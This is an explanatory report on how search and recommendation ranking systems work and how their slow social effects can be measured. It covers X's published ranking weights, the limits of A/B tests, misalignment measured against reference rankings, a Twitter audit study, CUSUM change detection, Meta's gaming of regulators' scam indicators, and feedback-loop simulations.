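# Monitoring the Long-Term Social and Ethical Effects of Search and Recommendation Systems

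## How ranking systems work and why their slow effects are hard to see

A ranking system is software that chooses and orders what a user sees. A search engine does this in answer to a query. Recommendation systems do it without one, as in the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) and the suggestions on Spotify, Netflix and Amazon. Search results tend to differ much less from person to person than recommendations do, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*.

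Some effects of a ranking system on people appear at once, in a click or a purchase. Others may take months or years, such as a change in what someone believes or in what a newspaper finds worth publishing. Stray and colleagues describe the evidence on social media's role in adolescent well-being, polarization and news consumption as mixed. The slower effects are hard to see partly because the systems are complicated and keep changing, and partly because the standard way of testing them suits quick effects.

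### From candidates to a ranked list

Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visibility Allocation Systems* that many ranking tools are essentially combinations of filtering and sorting. A search engine first filters documents, for instance by keeping every one that contains at least one word of the query. It then scores each remaining document on how well it fits the query and sorts them by score.

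A feed has no search query to show what the user wants, so its operator has to infer this from other signals. The usual one is engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Engagement is also commercially attractive because it represents attention that companies can sell to advertisers, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Established platforms typically use many signals and aim at more than short-run engagement, but predicted engagement is still central to most feeds.

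X offers an unusually well-documented example. In August 2026 the company released a much larger body of code than before, including the parameters that weight different signals, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*. An independent, AI-assisted reading of that code, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, follows a single request through it. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from strangers. For each post a model makes about sixty predictions, among them the probability that this viewer will like it, reply to it, copy its link or report it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

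score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

This example compares post A, a holiday photograph from an account the viewer follows, with post B, a stranger's barbed remark about politics. The weights below are X's from August 2026, but the probabilities are invented, and the sum leaves out the other predictions.

| Predicted action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
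|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0004 | −0.094 |
| Sum | | | 0.117 | | 0.166 |
| After the ×0.75 discount for strangers | | | 0.117 | | 0.125 |

The remark ranks higher. The viewer is less than half as likely to like it and four times as likely to report it, but the expected replies outweigh both. The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of past events, so the popular inference that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong, as JOPR explains.

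The system then adjusts the summed scores. For example, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5 per cent of its score. The system selects 50 posts but shows only 35, so that it has extras to replace any removed by a final round of visibility filters.

The weights change over time. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model's help, gives the weight of a like as 0.708 in December 2026. With that figure in the table and everything else unchanged, post A ranks above post B, 0.137 to 0.131. A study of "X's algorithm" therefore covers a particular version of it, and the finding may not apply to the next one.

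A post's score does not directly determine how many people see it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point about an earlier release of Twitter's algorithm in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (2023). At the time, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but those posts' reach could have grown by more or less than that, depending on the post and on how users responded.

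Like a search engine, a system that writes answers from retrieved pages first finds pages and scores them. It then passes the best few to a language model, which writes the answer. If four pages score 0.91, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.84 and the system passes on three, the fourth page has no part in the answer, although a search engine would have listed it just below the third. The user may also click on nothing, which leaves the operator with less data about what was useful.

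### The feedback loop and the chain of effects

The predictions come from models trained on past behaviour, which was a response to what the system had shown people. This creates a feedback loop. If post B sits at the top of many feeds, it collects replies. The next round of training then includes more evidence that posts like B draw replies, while post A, further down, has had less chance to draw any. This record doesn't establish that people would have chosen B if both posts had been equally prominent.

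Operators know about this problem, and X's code partly addresses it. The code can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed, giving it a chance to be seen. Mathematical models can isolate the details that determine whether such loops stabilize or steadily narrow what people see.

The effects of a ranking system begin with exposure, meaning what the system shows a user. Exposure changes behaviour within seconds. Beliefs and well-being change more slowly, and the system's logs do not record them. Netflix, for example, can count hours of viewing without knowing whether they were quality time or compulsive binge-watching.

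Once producers learn what the score favours, they make more of it, which changes the pool of candidates for everybody. X has evidently run into this. According to Mick, X now labels posts that seem to push people into replying and says that predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's score, though Mick could not confirm that this exclusion was switched on.

The broadest level is society, which includes people who never use the system. The outcome for society can be the opposite of the outcome for individuals, so *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) treats the two levels separately. For example, if a jazz listener and a metal listener both end up with the same mix of jazz, metal and pop, each hears a wider variety of music than before, but their listening has become more alike.

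### What an ordinary A/B test can pick up

Platforms routinely use A/B tests to evaluate changes to their rankings. The operator randomly assigns users to two groups, keeps one on the current ranking, gives the other a new version, and compares the groups' averages on some measure. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the new version. No other routine method supports a causal conclusion with so little effort.

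Measures come in different units, so researchers often express the difference as a standardised effect size:

*d* = (average in the new group − average in the old group) ÷ standard deviation

Small effects on very large populations deserve attention, but they are hard to measure. Suppose people rate a political party from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ, of 20 points. A new ranking lowers the average rating by 2 points, or 0.1 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a person in the middle moves from the 50th percentile of the original ratings to about the 46th. But the share of people at least two standard deviations below the old average rises from 2.3 to 2.9 per cent, or roughly 600,000 more people in a population of 100 million.

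Short tests are especially likely to miss effects that build up slowly. Suppose a ranking lowers well-being by a steady 0.01 standard deviations a month. After two weeks the gap is 0.005. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of *d* standard deviations, so this one would need 640,000. After two years the gap is 0.24, and fewer than 300 people in each group would be enough. A large platform can easily count clicks for 640,000 people, but getting that many to fill in a questionnaire about their well-being is much harder. In practice, therefore, the two-week test covers only clicks, and the operator never learns about the decline.

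Longer tests would not solve every problem. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that people in the comparison group are always partly exposed to the new ranking, because they respond to what people in the other group do. If the new version makes your friends angrier, you will read their angrier posts on the old version. This effect, called interference, can shrink the measured difference between the groups while the true effect grows. Tests can also miss how producers respond, because a publisher has much more reason to change its headlines for a ranking that reaches all users than for one that reaches one in a hundred.

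Averages can also hide losses among a minority of users. If 95 per cent of users gain one minute of something they value and 5 per cent lose ten minutes, the average rises by 0.45 minutes and the change looks like a success.

### What the Dagstuhl group found missing

In May 2024, 41 researchers and practitioners from 16 countries met at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to discuss how to evaluate recommender systems. One working group discussed long-term impact, and its conclusions form section 4.5 of *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, edited by Bauer, Said and Zangerle. The group said that the field mostly measures effects over too short a time. In one of its examples, a service recommends greener habits. An enthusiast who clicks on everything and soon loses interest can score higher on short-term measures than a cautious user who slowly changes how they live.

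The group wanted datasets that follow users for several years and record more than ratings and clicks. It also wanted them to record which recommendations were shown, because otherwise researchers cannot tell whether a user passed over an item or never saw it. The group asked for a fixed set of metrics, measured at regular intervals, and for survey questions about attitudes and about behaviour outside the system. "If you want to measure change, do not change the measure", it advised. The advice is sound but hard to follow, since the group also admits that new questions keep arising for which the old data are inadequate.

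Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, were rare. The four user studies the group cites as examples lasted between six weeks and about three months. The group also proposed a journal track for registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study's design before anyone collects data. Researchers then can't switch to a more favorable metric if click rates are disappointing.

The group thought that running A/B tests for longer often interferes with an operator's other aims and has its own pitfalls. One form of longer test uses a holdback group, a random set of users who stay on an old version for months. The group considered short-term proxies more feasible, provided that someone periodically checks them against the long-term goal. But those checks require the same long-term data that the group found missing.

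Work since then has made more progress on vocabulary and documentation than on data. Pappalardo and colleagues sorted 144 studies by method and outcome. Polarization alone has at least twelve definitions in this literature. Ionescu and colleagues proposed diagramming how data flow through a whole system and logging each change to it, so that later shifts in outcomes can be compared with the operator's changes. They use school choice as their example. X's 2026 releases let outsiders read the weights at a given date. None of these provides a multi-year record that links what people were shown to their own reports of how they are doing.

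### Detecting, attributing and judging

Monitoring a system in use involves three tasks. Suppose hostile comments on a country's largest feed seem to rise by a third over two years.

The first task is to establish that the change happened. The measured rise might come from a new definition of hostility, an updated classifier, or the arrival of different users.

The next step is to find out whether ranking caused the change, which means comparing what happened with what would have happened under another ranking. An election or a war could produce the same change. Stray and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate a recommender's effects from the effects of what users themselves create, read and share across several platforms. Display, search and the available buttons, which are separate from ranking, also contribute.

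The last task is to judge the change against a goal. Some of those comments may express justified anger at a government, and a community that values free expression will weigh them differently from one that puts safety first. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a careful time series can show a change without identifying its cause, and a clean experiment can isolate an effect that nobody minds.

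Several kinds of evidence can help with these tasks. Researchers use mathematical models and simulations to work out what a feedback loop would do under stated assumptions. Outside auditors run automated accounts or repeated queries on a live system and record the results. Recordings of real use, often donated by volunteers, show what people saw and clicked. Repeated surveys cover users' experiences and attitudes that logs don't record. In experiments, researchers change the ranking for randomly chosen people and compare them with others. Official reports, which European law now requires of the largest services, contain what operators and their auditors say about the risks.

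## Turning a community's goals into a test for misalignment

A rise in hostile comments counts against a ranking system only if somebody has decided how much hostility is too much, and for whom. The system's operator, its users, non-users it affects, an elected body, or a panel of citizens could decide this. Someone must then choose a quantity to measure, another ranking to compare with, and a rule for when a change deserves attention. Each of these choices can change whether the system is judged to be misaligned.

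### Who could set the goals

The operator has the data and can change the ranking quickly. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, Google or Spotify, describe how a company might build a value into its product. In their example, a news service wants its readers to understand several political perspectives. The staff study what could go wrong, choose a measure of diversity, compare designs, then build one and test it. They argue for the design inside the company, limit how far later product changes may lower the measure, and keep checking whether readers become more tolerant.

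Such a goal may cost money, however. Reuters reporting from 2025, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes internal Meta documents about scam advertisements. According to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions costing more than 0.15 per cent of the company's revenue, or about $135 million. Meta's spokesman said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager in charge at Meta wrote of "specific revenue guardrails", whereas Stray and colleagues use "guardrail" for a limit that protects a value such as diversity.

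Users know what the system is like to use, but they can want things that harm them. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if someone requests dieting videos and it can infer that they have an eating disorder. A poll of current users also misses everyone who has left in disgust. Mitra (2024), in *Search and Society*, warns that audits often rely on signed-in users, who tend to be more loyal and satisfied than other users.

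People who never open the app can be affected too. For example, the residents of a quiet village have to live with the crowds that a travel feed sends there. But they have no accounts and nobody has a list of them, so in practice whoever is best organised will speak on their behalf.

A legislature can claim to represent both users and non-users, but only within its own borders. Taiwan's digital ministry said that scam investment advertisements fell by 96 per cent after Taiwan made platforms verify advertisers' identities, but Meta's own experiments showed that its system rerouted the blocked advertisements to users in other countries (Reuters, in Carrier Management, 2025). Governments also have an interest in how feeds treat their critics, which is a reason to keep them away from detailed decisions about political content.

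Citizens' panels bring together a small group, often chosen by lot, to hear evidence and then decide. Stray and colleagues cite a related case in which representatives of those involved helped define the ranking function for a system that matches surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. Everyone there presumably wanted the food delivered, whereas the users of a global feed share no such purpose. Panel members who have heard a week of evidence may also stop thinking like the public they represent, and an operator can ignore their decisions unless bound by law or contract.

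Mitra, a researcher at Microsoft, objects to the starting point of this discussion. Mitra argues that researchers who study fairness in search mostly accept that a few companies control access to information, and ask how those companies should use that control. For example, some have tried to give left-wing and right-wing sources fair exposure in search results. In Mitra's view, this treats the two sides as fixed and equally deserving, and makes it seem acceptable for the systems' owners to have such influence over public debate. Mitra also argues that some systems may need to be dismantled, and that making them fairer distracts from that. Mitra wants researchers to say openly what kind of society their tools are meant to help create, and how.

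The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Stray and colleagues also want outsiders to help choose the metrics. Mitra is right that measuring a feed's effects cannot detect a power its owner has not yet used. Even if a feed passes every test that a citizens' panel sets, its owner can still rewrite the ranking the next morning. But a call to reimagine search does not give a regulator anything to check next month, and people who want to replace a system need evidence of what it does. Measurement is useful on either view, as long as nobody treats a good score as proof that the right people control the system.

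### From a goal to an indicator

Goals usually start out too vague to measure. *Not Just Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues, 2024) separates a goal from its operationalization, which turns the goal into something observable, and notes that fairness research often skips straight to the metric. Operators face the same problem with vague goals. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that the aim of keeping users entertained does not determine which post a system should show next, so the system needs a more specific stand-in.

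"Less hostility" could mean fewer insults, fewer threats, or less contempt between political parties, and each would need to be measured separately. For the news service, Stray and colleagues suggest asking human raters whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from multiple perspectives. Software can learn from these ratings to score the sets that people haven't rated. The rest of this section uses a simpler example, in which a community that wants a less harmful feed runs a weekly survey and tracks the share of users who say something in the feed harmed them during the past week.

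A good indicator agrees with other accepted measures of the same thing and gives similar results when repeated. It should also mean the same thing for different people. Time spent on an article fails this test if older users read more slowly, because they then look more satisfied than they are. Indicators of benefit to producers can mislead in a similar way. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers often treat a high position as if it were the benefit itself. A job applicant whom employers discriminate against may gain little from an equal place in the list, and no applicant gains from a top position after the vacancy has closed.

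People also need to accept the indicator. Users have more reason to trust a measure they helped design than one the operator designed in private, even if both track the same outcome equally well.

### What people click and what they say they want

Economists infer *revealed preferences* from what people do, and learn *stated preferences* by asking them. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences. If you reply to a post, the system treats the reply as evidence that you want more posts like it.

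Someone may reply to a post because it infuriated them. Behaviour also reflects habit, impulse and what was available. Stated preferences have faults too, since people give answers that make them look good and small changes in wording can shift the results. For such reasons, economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, from a list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and rule conformity. The researchers then correlated the order in which each person ranked these values with the order in which they appeared elsewhere, where 1 means the same order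 and −1 means the reverse.

Posts from the accounts people followed correlated moderately with their values (0.30), while the algorithm's selection from those posts had a slight negative correlation (−0.15). Participants' own likes and reposts also fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies showed almost no correlation (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Epstein and colleagues note that X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to code the company published in 2023. They suspect a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and receive more of them. This is plausible but thinly supported, since the study recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with labelled values, from 149 people, and few were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

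Many platforms already use some stated preferences by training models to predict how a user would answer a question such as "How interested are you in this post?" and adding the prediction to the score. Real answers are scarce and predictions can diverge from them, so Stray and colleagues want operators to keep comparing the two.

A community's goal can differ from both what its members choose and what they say they prefer. Everybody in a town might choose posts from their own political side, and say they prefer them, while also wanting the town's citizens to hear each other out.

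### Misalignment as a difference between two rankings

Suppose 10.75 per cent of a group's members report harm in a typical week. This figure says nothing yet about the ranking, because some of them might have reported harm under any ranking at all. A measure of misalignment for group *g* therefore needs a comparison:

M_g = E[Y | deployed ranking] − E[Y | reference ranking]

Y is the indicator and E is its average over the members of the group. If Y counts a harm, a lasting positive M_g means that the deployed ranking, the one in use, does worse than the reference. If Y counts something good, a negative value does. Both averages describe how the same people would fare at the same time under each ranking. Comparing users who have chosen a chronological feed with users who have not would give a different and probably misleading answer, because they differ in other ways.

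The choice of reference can reverse the verdict, as these invented figures show:

| Reference ranking | Harm reports under it | M_g, in points | What the reference takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 10.0% | +0.75 | Whom people follow and what those accounts post |
| Ranking by stated preference | 9.0% | +1.75 | That people should get what they ask for |
| Last year's version | 12.0% | −1.25 | That last year's version was acceptable |

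An operator could correctly report that its feed has improved since last year, while a critic correctly reports that the feed does more harm than a chronological one.

A chronological feed is easy to explain and some platforms already offer one, but it isn't a neutral baseline. It favours accounts that post constantly, and it is still shaped by the ranking it is supposed to test, because people follow accounts that the ranking showed them and producers learn to post what it rewards. Ranking by stated preference has a different bias. If the indicator is also stated preference, and both rankings choose the same number of posts from the same pool, the deployed ranking cannot score higher. Comparison with an earlier version can show whether a particular update did damage, but it will not reveal a fault that both versions share.

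The choice of group matters just as much. The overall rate could rise from 10 to 10.75 per cent because everyone is slightly worse off, or because the rate rose from 10 to 25 per cent in a group that makes up a twentieth of users and stayed the same for everyone else. If everyone else's rate instead fell to 9.2 per cent, the overall rate would stay at 10 per cent and would not show the harm to that group.

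Ekstrand and colleagues give examples of how designing for the "default user" fails some people. A child who searches for "Sven movie" probably wants *Frozen*, but a search engine may read "Sven" as a misspelling and return *Se7en*, a film about gruesome murders. Another system keeps recommending baby products to someone who has lost a pregnancy. In Epstein and colleagues' study, the average was −0.15, but the figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. So the same feed could conflict mildly with one party's values and fit mildly with the other's.

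### A measured case: Twitter in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured such differences on a live system. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They excluded advertisements.

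Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, in random order. They said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility to the other side (the "out-group"), and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They also had the language model GPT-4 make the judgments about authors and content, and the overall pattern was the same.

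Each figure in the table is an M_g for all participants, with the chronological feed as the reference. The unit is the outcome's standard deviation in that feed.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
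| Hostility to the out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the out-group | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that people return to a service that cheers them up. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Overall, they liked the engagement ranking's tweets slightly better than the chronological ones, but they liked its political tweets less. Internal experiments at Twitter had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service. For political content, at least, that extra time is poor evidence that people were getting what they wanted.

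The researchers then tested a ranking by stated preference. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had judged as 1 if the person wanted such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement ranking.

The new ranking also had a drawback. It reduced partisanship almost entirely by showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. It reduced hostility by removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed. A community that wanted less anger would call the new ranking an improvement, but one that wanted people to hear from their opponents might not. In a variant, Milli and colleagues used hostility only to break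 ties between equally wanted tweets, which greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side, so the drawback may be avoidable.

These are good measurements of what one version of Twitter selected and how people immediately reacted. They do not show lasting effects, because the researchers took a single snapshot of each person's feeds and asked about each tweet right after showing it. The participants were more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and younger, with 53 per cent under 35 compared with 33 per cent. The test of stated preferences used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already chosen for engagement. A platform could search a far larger pool for civil posts by opponents, which people might welcome.

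### An alarm for a lasting rise

An audit like this describes one moment. To catch slow changes, a monitor has to repeat a measurement and decide when a rise is more than noise. One standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses until they become hard to dismiss:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is this week's figure, μ is the normal level, and k is an allowance that keeps trivial excesses from adding up. S starts at zero and never falls below it. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a limit.

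Suppose 10 per cent of users normally report harm each week, k is 0.25 points and the limit is 2.5. If the rate rises to 10.75 per cent and stays there, S gains 0.5 every week. It reaches 2.5 in week five and passes the limit in week six, at 3.0. A single week at 12 per cent would raise S to 1.75, and seven normal weeks would then bring it back to zero without an alarm.

Suppose the weekly survey figure varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as it would with about 3,600 independent answers a week. If the errors are normally distributed, the cumulative sum rule gives a false alarm about once every 930 weeks on average and detects the rise to 10.75 per cent in about six weeks. A simpler rule that raises an alarm after any single week above 11.5 per cent has a similar rate of false alarms but takes about 15 weeks to detect the same rise. With only 900 answers a week, however,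 the standard deviation doubles, and the cumulative sum rule with the same settings gives a false alarm roughly every six months.

The baseline also needs protection, because regular updates can hide the slow decline that the monitoring is meant to find. If harm reports rise by 0.02 points a week, about one point a year, then with μ fixed, S passes the limit in week 28, leaving noise aside. But if the monitor resets μ to the current rate every quarter, the excess never grows large enough to trigger the alarm.

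Watching many indicators makes false alarms routine. Ten indicators for each of twenty groups makes 200 cumulative sums, and if each gives a false alarm every 930 weeks on average, together they produce about eleven a year. One response is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that this limit can fail when monitoring has no fixed end. If nothing ever changes and the system is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, then when it does, every change it has reported is false, however long the average wait for a false alarm.

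They suggest dividing the error by the expected length of monitoring, a ratio they call *error over patience*. Someone who expects to monitor for 100 weeks and will accept a false discovery rate of 10 per cent needs a ratio of at most 0.001 per week. This also implies that, when nothing has changed, the first alarm from the whole set takes at least 1,000 weeks on average. Achieving even that with 200 separate cumulative sums requires raising the limit in the example from 2.5 to about 5.2, which delays the alarm for the rise to 10.75 per cent from week six to week eleven. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a worse trade-off under strict control of the false discovery rate, where the threshold keeps rising, so changes that come late can take a very long time to detect.

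A monitor can recover some speed by testing only whether something has changed, not where. Methods that pool moderate evidence from many indicators can detect a change sooner, and knowing that one has occurred may be enough to start an investigation.

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause, because the rule compares this month with the past, while M_g compares two rankings at the same time. Platforms can partly address this by keeping a holdback group on the reference ranking and applying the rule to the difference between that group and everyone else. The effect of an election, for example, would then largely cancel out because it reaches both groups, although interference between them can still blur the comparison.

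### When communities want opposite things

Personal settings can resolve some conflicts, such as when campaigners want more politics in their feeds and other people want less. They don't help when the goal concerns what other people see. For example, members of a church may want posts mocking their faith to spread less, while former members want those posts to reach people who are thinking of leaving.

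In such cases, the measurements alone don't determine which ranking is better. Suppose group A makes up 60 per cent of users and group B 40 per cent. A new ranking lowers A's rate of harm reports from 12 to 10 per cent and raises B's from 8 to 10. The overall rate falls from 10.4 to 10 per cent and the two groups' rates become equal, so a community that cares about averages or about equality should approve the change. A rule that no group may become worse off would block it. That rule would also preserve B's advantage, because giving every group a veto favours the existing ranking.

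Giving both sides equal weight isn't neutral either. Mitra calls it "algorithmic bothsidism" when a system assumes that the two ends of a political debate deserve the same exposure. The objection to equal weight is strongest where one group's goal is to drive the other off the platform. Bridging ranking tries to avoid the conflict by favouring posts that people on both sides value, but there may not be many. Whoever has the authority to set the goals still has to make a political choice. Monitors can at least publish M_g for each group, to show which groups lose out, and set the decision rule before anyone knows whom it will favour.

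### When people game the indicator

Once an indicator has consequences, people have a reason to improve the number by the easiest means available. This is *Goodhart's law*, and teachers who "teach to the test" are a familiar example.

According to the Reuters account in Carrier Management, Meta learned that Japanese regulators were judging its record on scams by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the apparent scams they found. Within months they found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing. Japan did not impose the advertiser verification that Meta had feared, and Meta added the tactic to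 a "general global playbook".

Meta's spokesman said that there was nothing misleading about this, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. That is partly fair, since each deletion spared some users a scam. But the searches had been useful because they gave a rough sample of all the scam advertisements. If the regulators' keywords find 1,000 of 10,000 scam advertisements and staff delete 950 of those, the indicator falls by 95 per cent but the actual problem falls by only 9.5 per cent. The documents also describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", which is hard to reconcile with an innocent clean-up.

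European regulators have since looked beyond search results. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, reports that on 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta breaks EU law by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. The Commission's investigation indicates that such advertisements have been shown billions of times in the EU. Meta can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

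Producers and users can game indicators too. Patro and colleagues warn that a seller can create duplicate profiles to collect extra shares of "fair" exposure. If reports of harm affected the ranking, organised groups would have a reason to report their opponents' posts. Even without gaming, a fall in reports may not mean less harm, because people who get no response may stop reporting. Meta's spokesman cited a 58 per cent drop in user reports of scam advertisements over 18 months as a sign of progress. But according to an internal document from 2023, the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

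An indicator is harder to game if the operator cannot tell which cases will count. Outsiders can draw a fresh random sample of what users saw, or publish their method while keeping the exact queries private. They can also check the indicator against harm recorded elsewhere. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 per cent of payment-related scam losses in 2023. Cleaning up a search page would do little to change that figure, although it becomes available late and omits victims who never report their losses.

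## Mathematical models and simulations of feedback loops

A mathematical model of a ranking system represents the users, the items and the ranking with explicit rules, and a simulation runs those rules on a computer. A researcher can simulate one population for ten years, return to the first day, change a single rule and run the ten years again. A real platform evolves as one unit, as Lucherini, Sun and colleagues point out in *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, so researchers have no second copy to compare it with. Its logs are also limited because they reflect only the version of the system that was running at the time, as *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes.

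The results of a simulation show only what its rules produce, and it is often hard to determine whether a real platform follows similar rules.

### Two equally good songs

Suppose a system offers two songs, A and B, that people like equally, and each starts with one click. The system shows each visitor one song, choosing A with a probability equal to A's share of all clicks so far, and the visitor always clicks on the song shown. Mathematicians call this a *Pólya urn* because it works like drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

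The first visitor sees A with probability 1/2. If that happens, A has two of the three clicks, so the second visitor sees A with probability 2/3. The chance that A gets both clicks is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B gets both with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one click each. More generally, after *n* visitors, A is equally likely to have gained any number of clicks from 0 to *n*. In the long run, A's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. It ends above 90 per cent in a tenth of runs and below 10 per cent in another tenth, so one song gets more than 90 per cent of the clicks in a fifth of runs.

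A's average share across many runs stays at exactly one half, so the average does not reveal lopsided results in individual runs. Because the share settles within each run, a lopsided result looks like a stable preference.

The outcome is sensitive to the rules. If each song starts with ten clicks, one of them ends above 90 per cent in fewer than one run in 100,000. If the system always shows the leader, the first click determines which song wins. If it instead picks at random for 10 per cent of visitors, the shares eventually return to one half, but slowly. A song with 90 per cent of the clicks after 1,000 visitors would, on average, still have about 70 per cent after a million. Long-run results may therefore be a poor guide to what happens within the lifetime of a real service.

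Larger simulations can contain the same mechanism. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 users of a social network over 30 days. Users who reacted or commented picked a post at random from a feed of 12, so quality did not affect their choice. When the feed ranked all recent posts by popularity, early engagement predicted later exposure almost perfectly. Giving priority to popular posts from followed accounts weakened this link, but it also shifted exposure towards creators who already had many connections. The link disappeared under *collaborative filtering*, which recommends what similar users liked.

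### Simulated users with fixed tastes

Unlike the system in the urn model, which only counts clicks, real recommenders use clicks to estimate tastes. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated what happens when recommenders keep estimating tastes from clicks they have influenced. The simulation had 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items arrived and every user chose one item, guided by its position in the list and a slightly imperfect idea of what they would enjoy. The simulation compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an "ideal" one that had access to every user's true tastes.

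They paired each user with the person the recommender rated most similar, then measured how much the pair's choices overlapped using the *Jaccard index*. This is the number of items both people chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two people choose ten items each and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

When the recommenders trained only once, pairs of users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to its level. The extra similarity kept growing when the recommenders retrained after every round, without a matching increase in how much users enjoyed their choices. Users whose choices converged most generally benefited least.

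In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) released open-source software for building simulations like this. They found 15 earlier simulation studies of recommenders and related systems, 12 of which used custom software. To test their own software, they rebuilt Chaney and colleagues' study, ran 400 trials of each recommender and reached a similar conclusion.

*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021), by the same Princeton group, reports that reproducing this study and one other took months, and that an early misreading reversed the result. The group had paired users by their true tastes instead of by the recommender's estimate of those tastes, a difference of one line among hundreds. Two of the recommenders then appeared to make users less alike than the ideal one did, presumably because an ideal recommender gives nearly identical lists to two people with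 nearly identical tastes, leaving little room for another recommender to make them more alike. Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, so the claim that recommenders make people too similar depends partly on which users are compared.

### The diversity paradox

Some studies have found that recommendations broaden what each person consumes but concentrate what the population consumes, a pattern researchers call the *diversity paradox*. Other studies have found that individuals' choices narrow too. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this disagreement comes from measuring diversity only at the end of a study.

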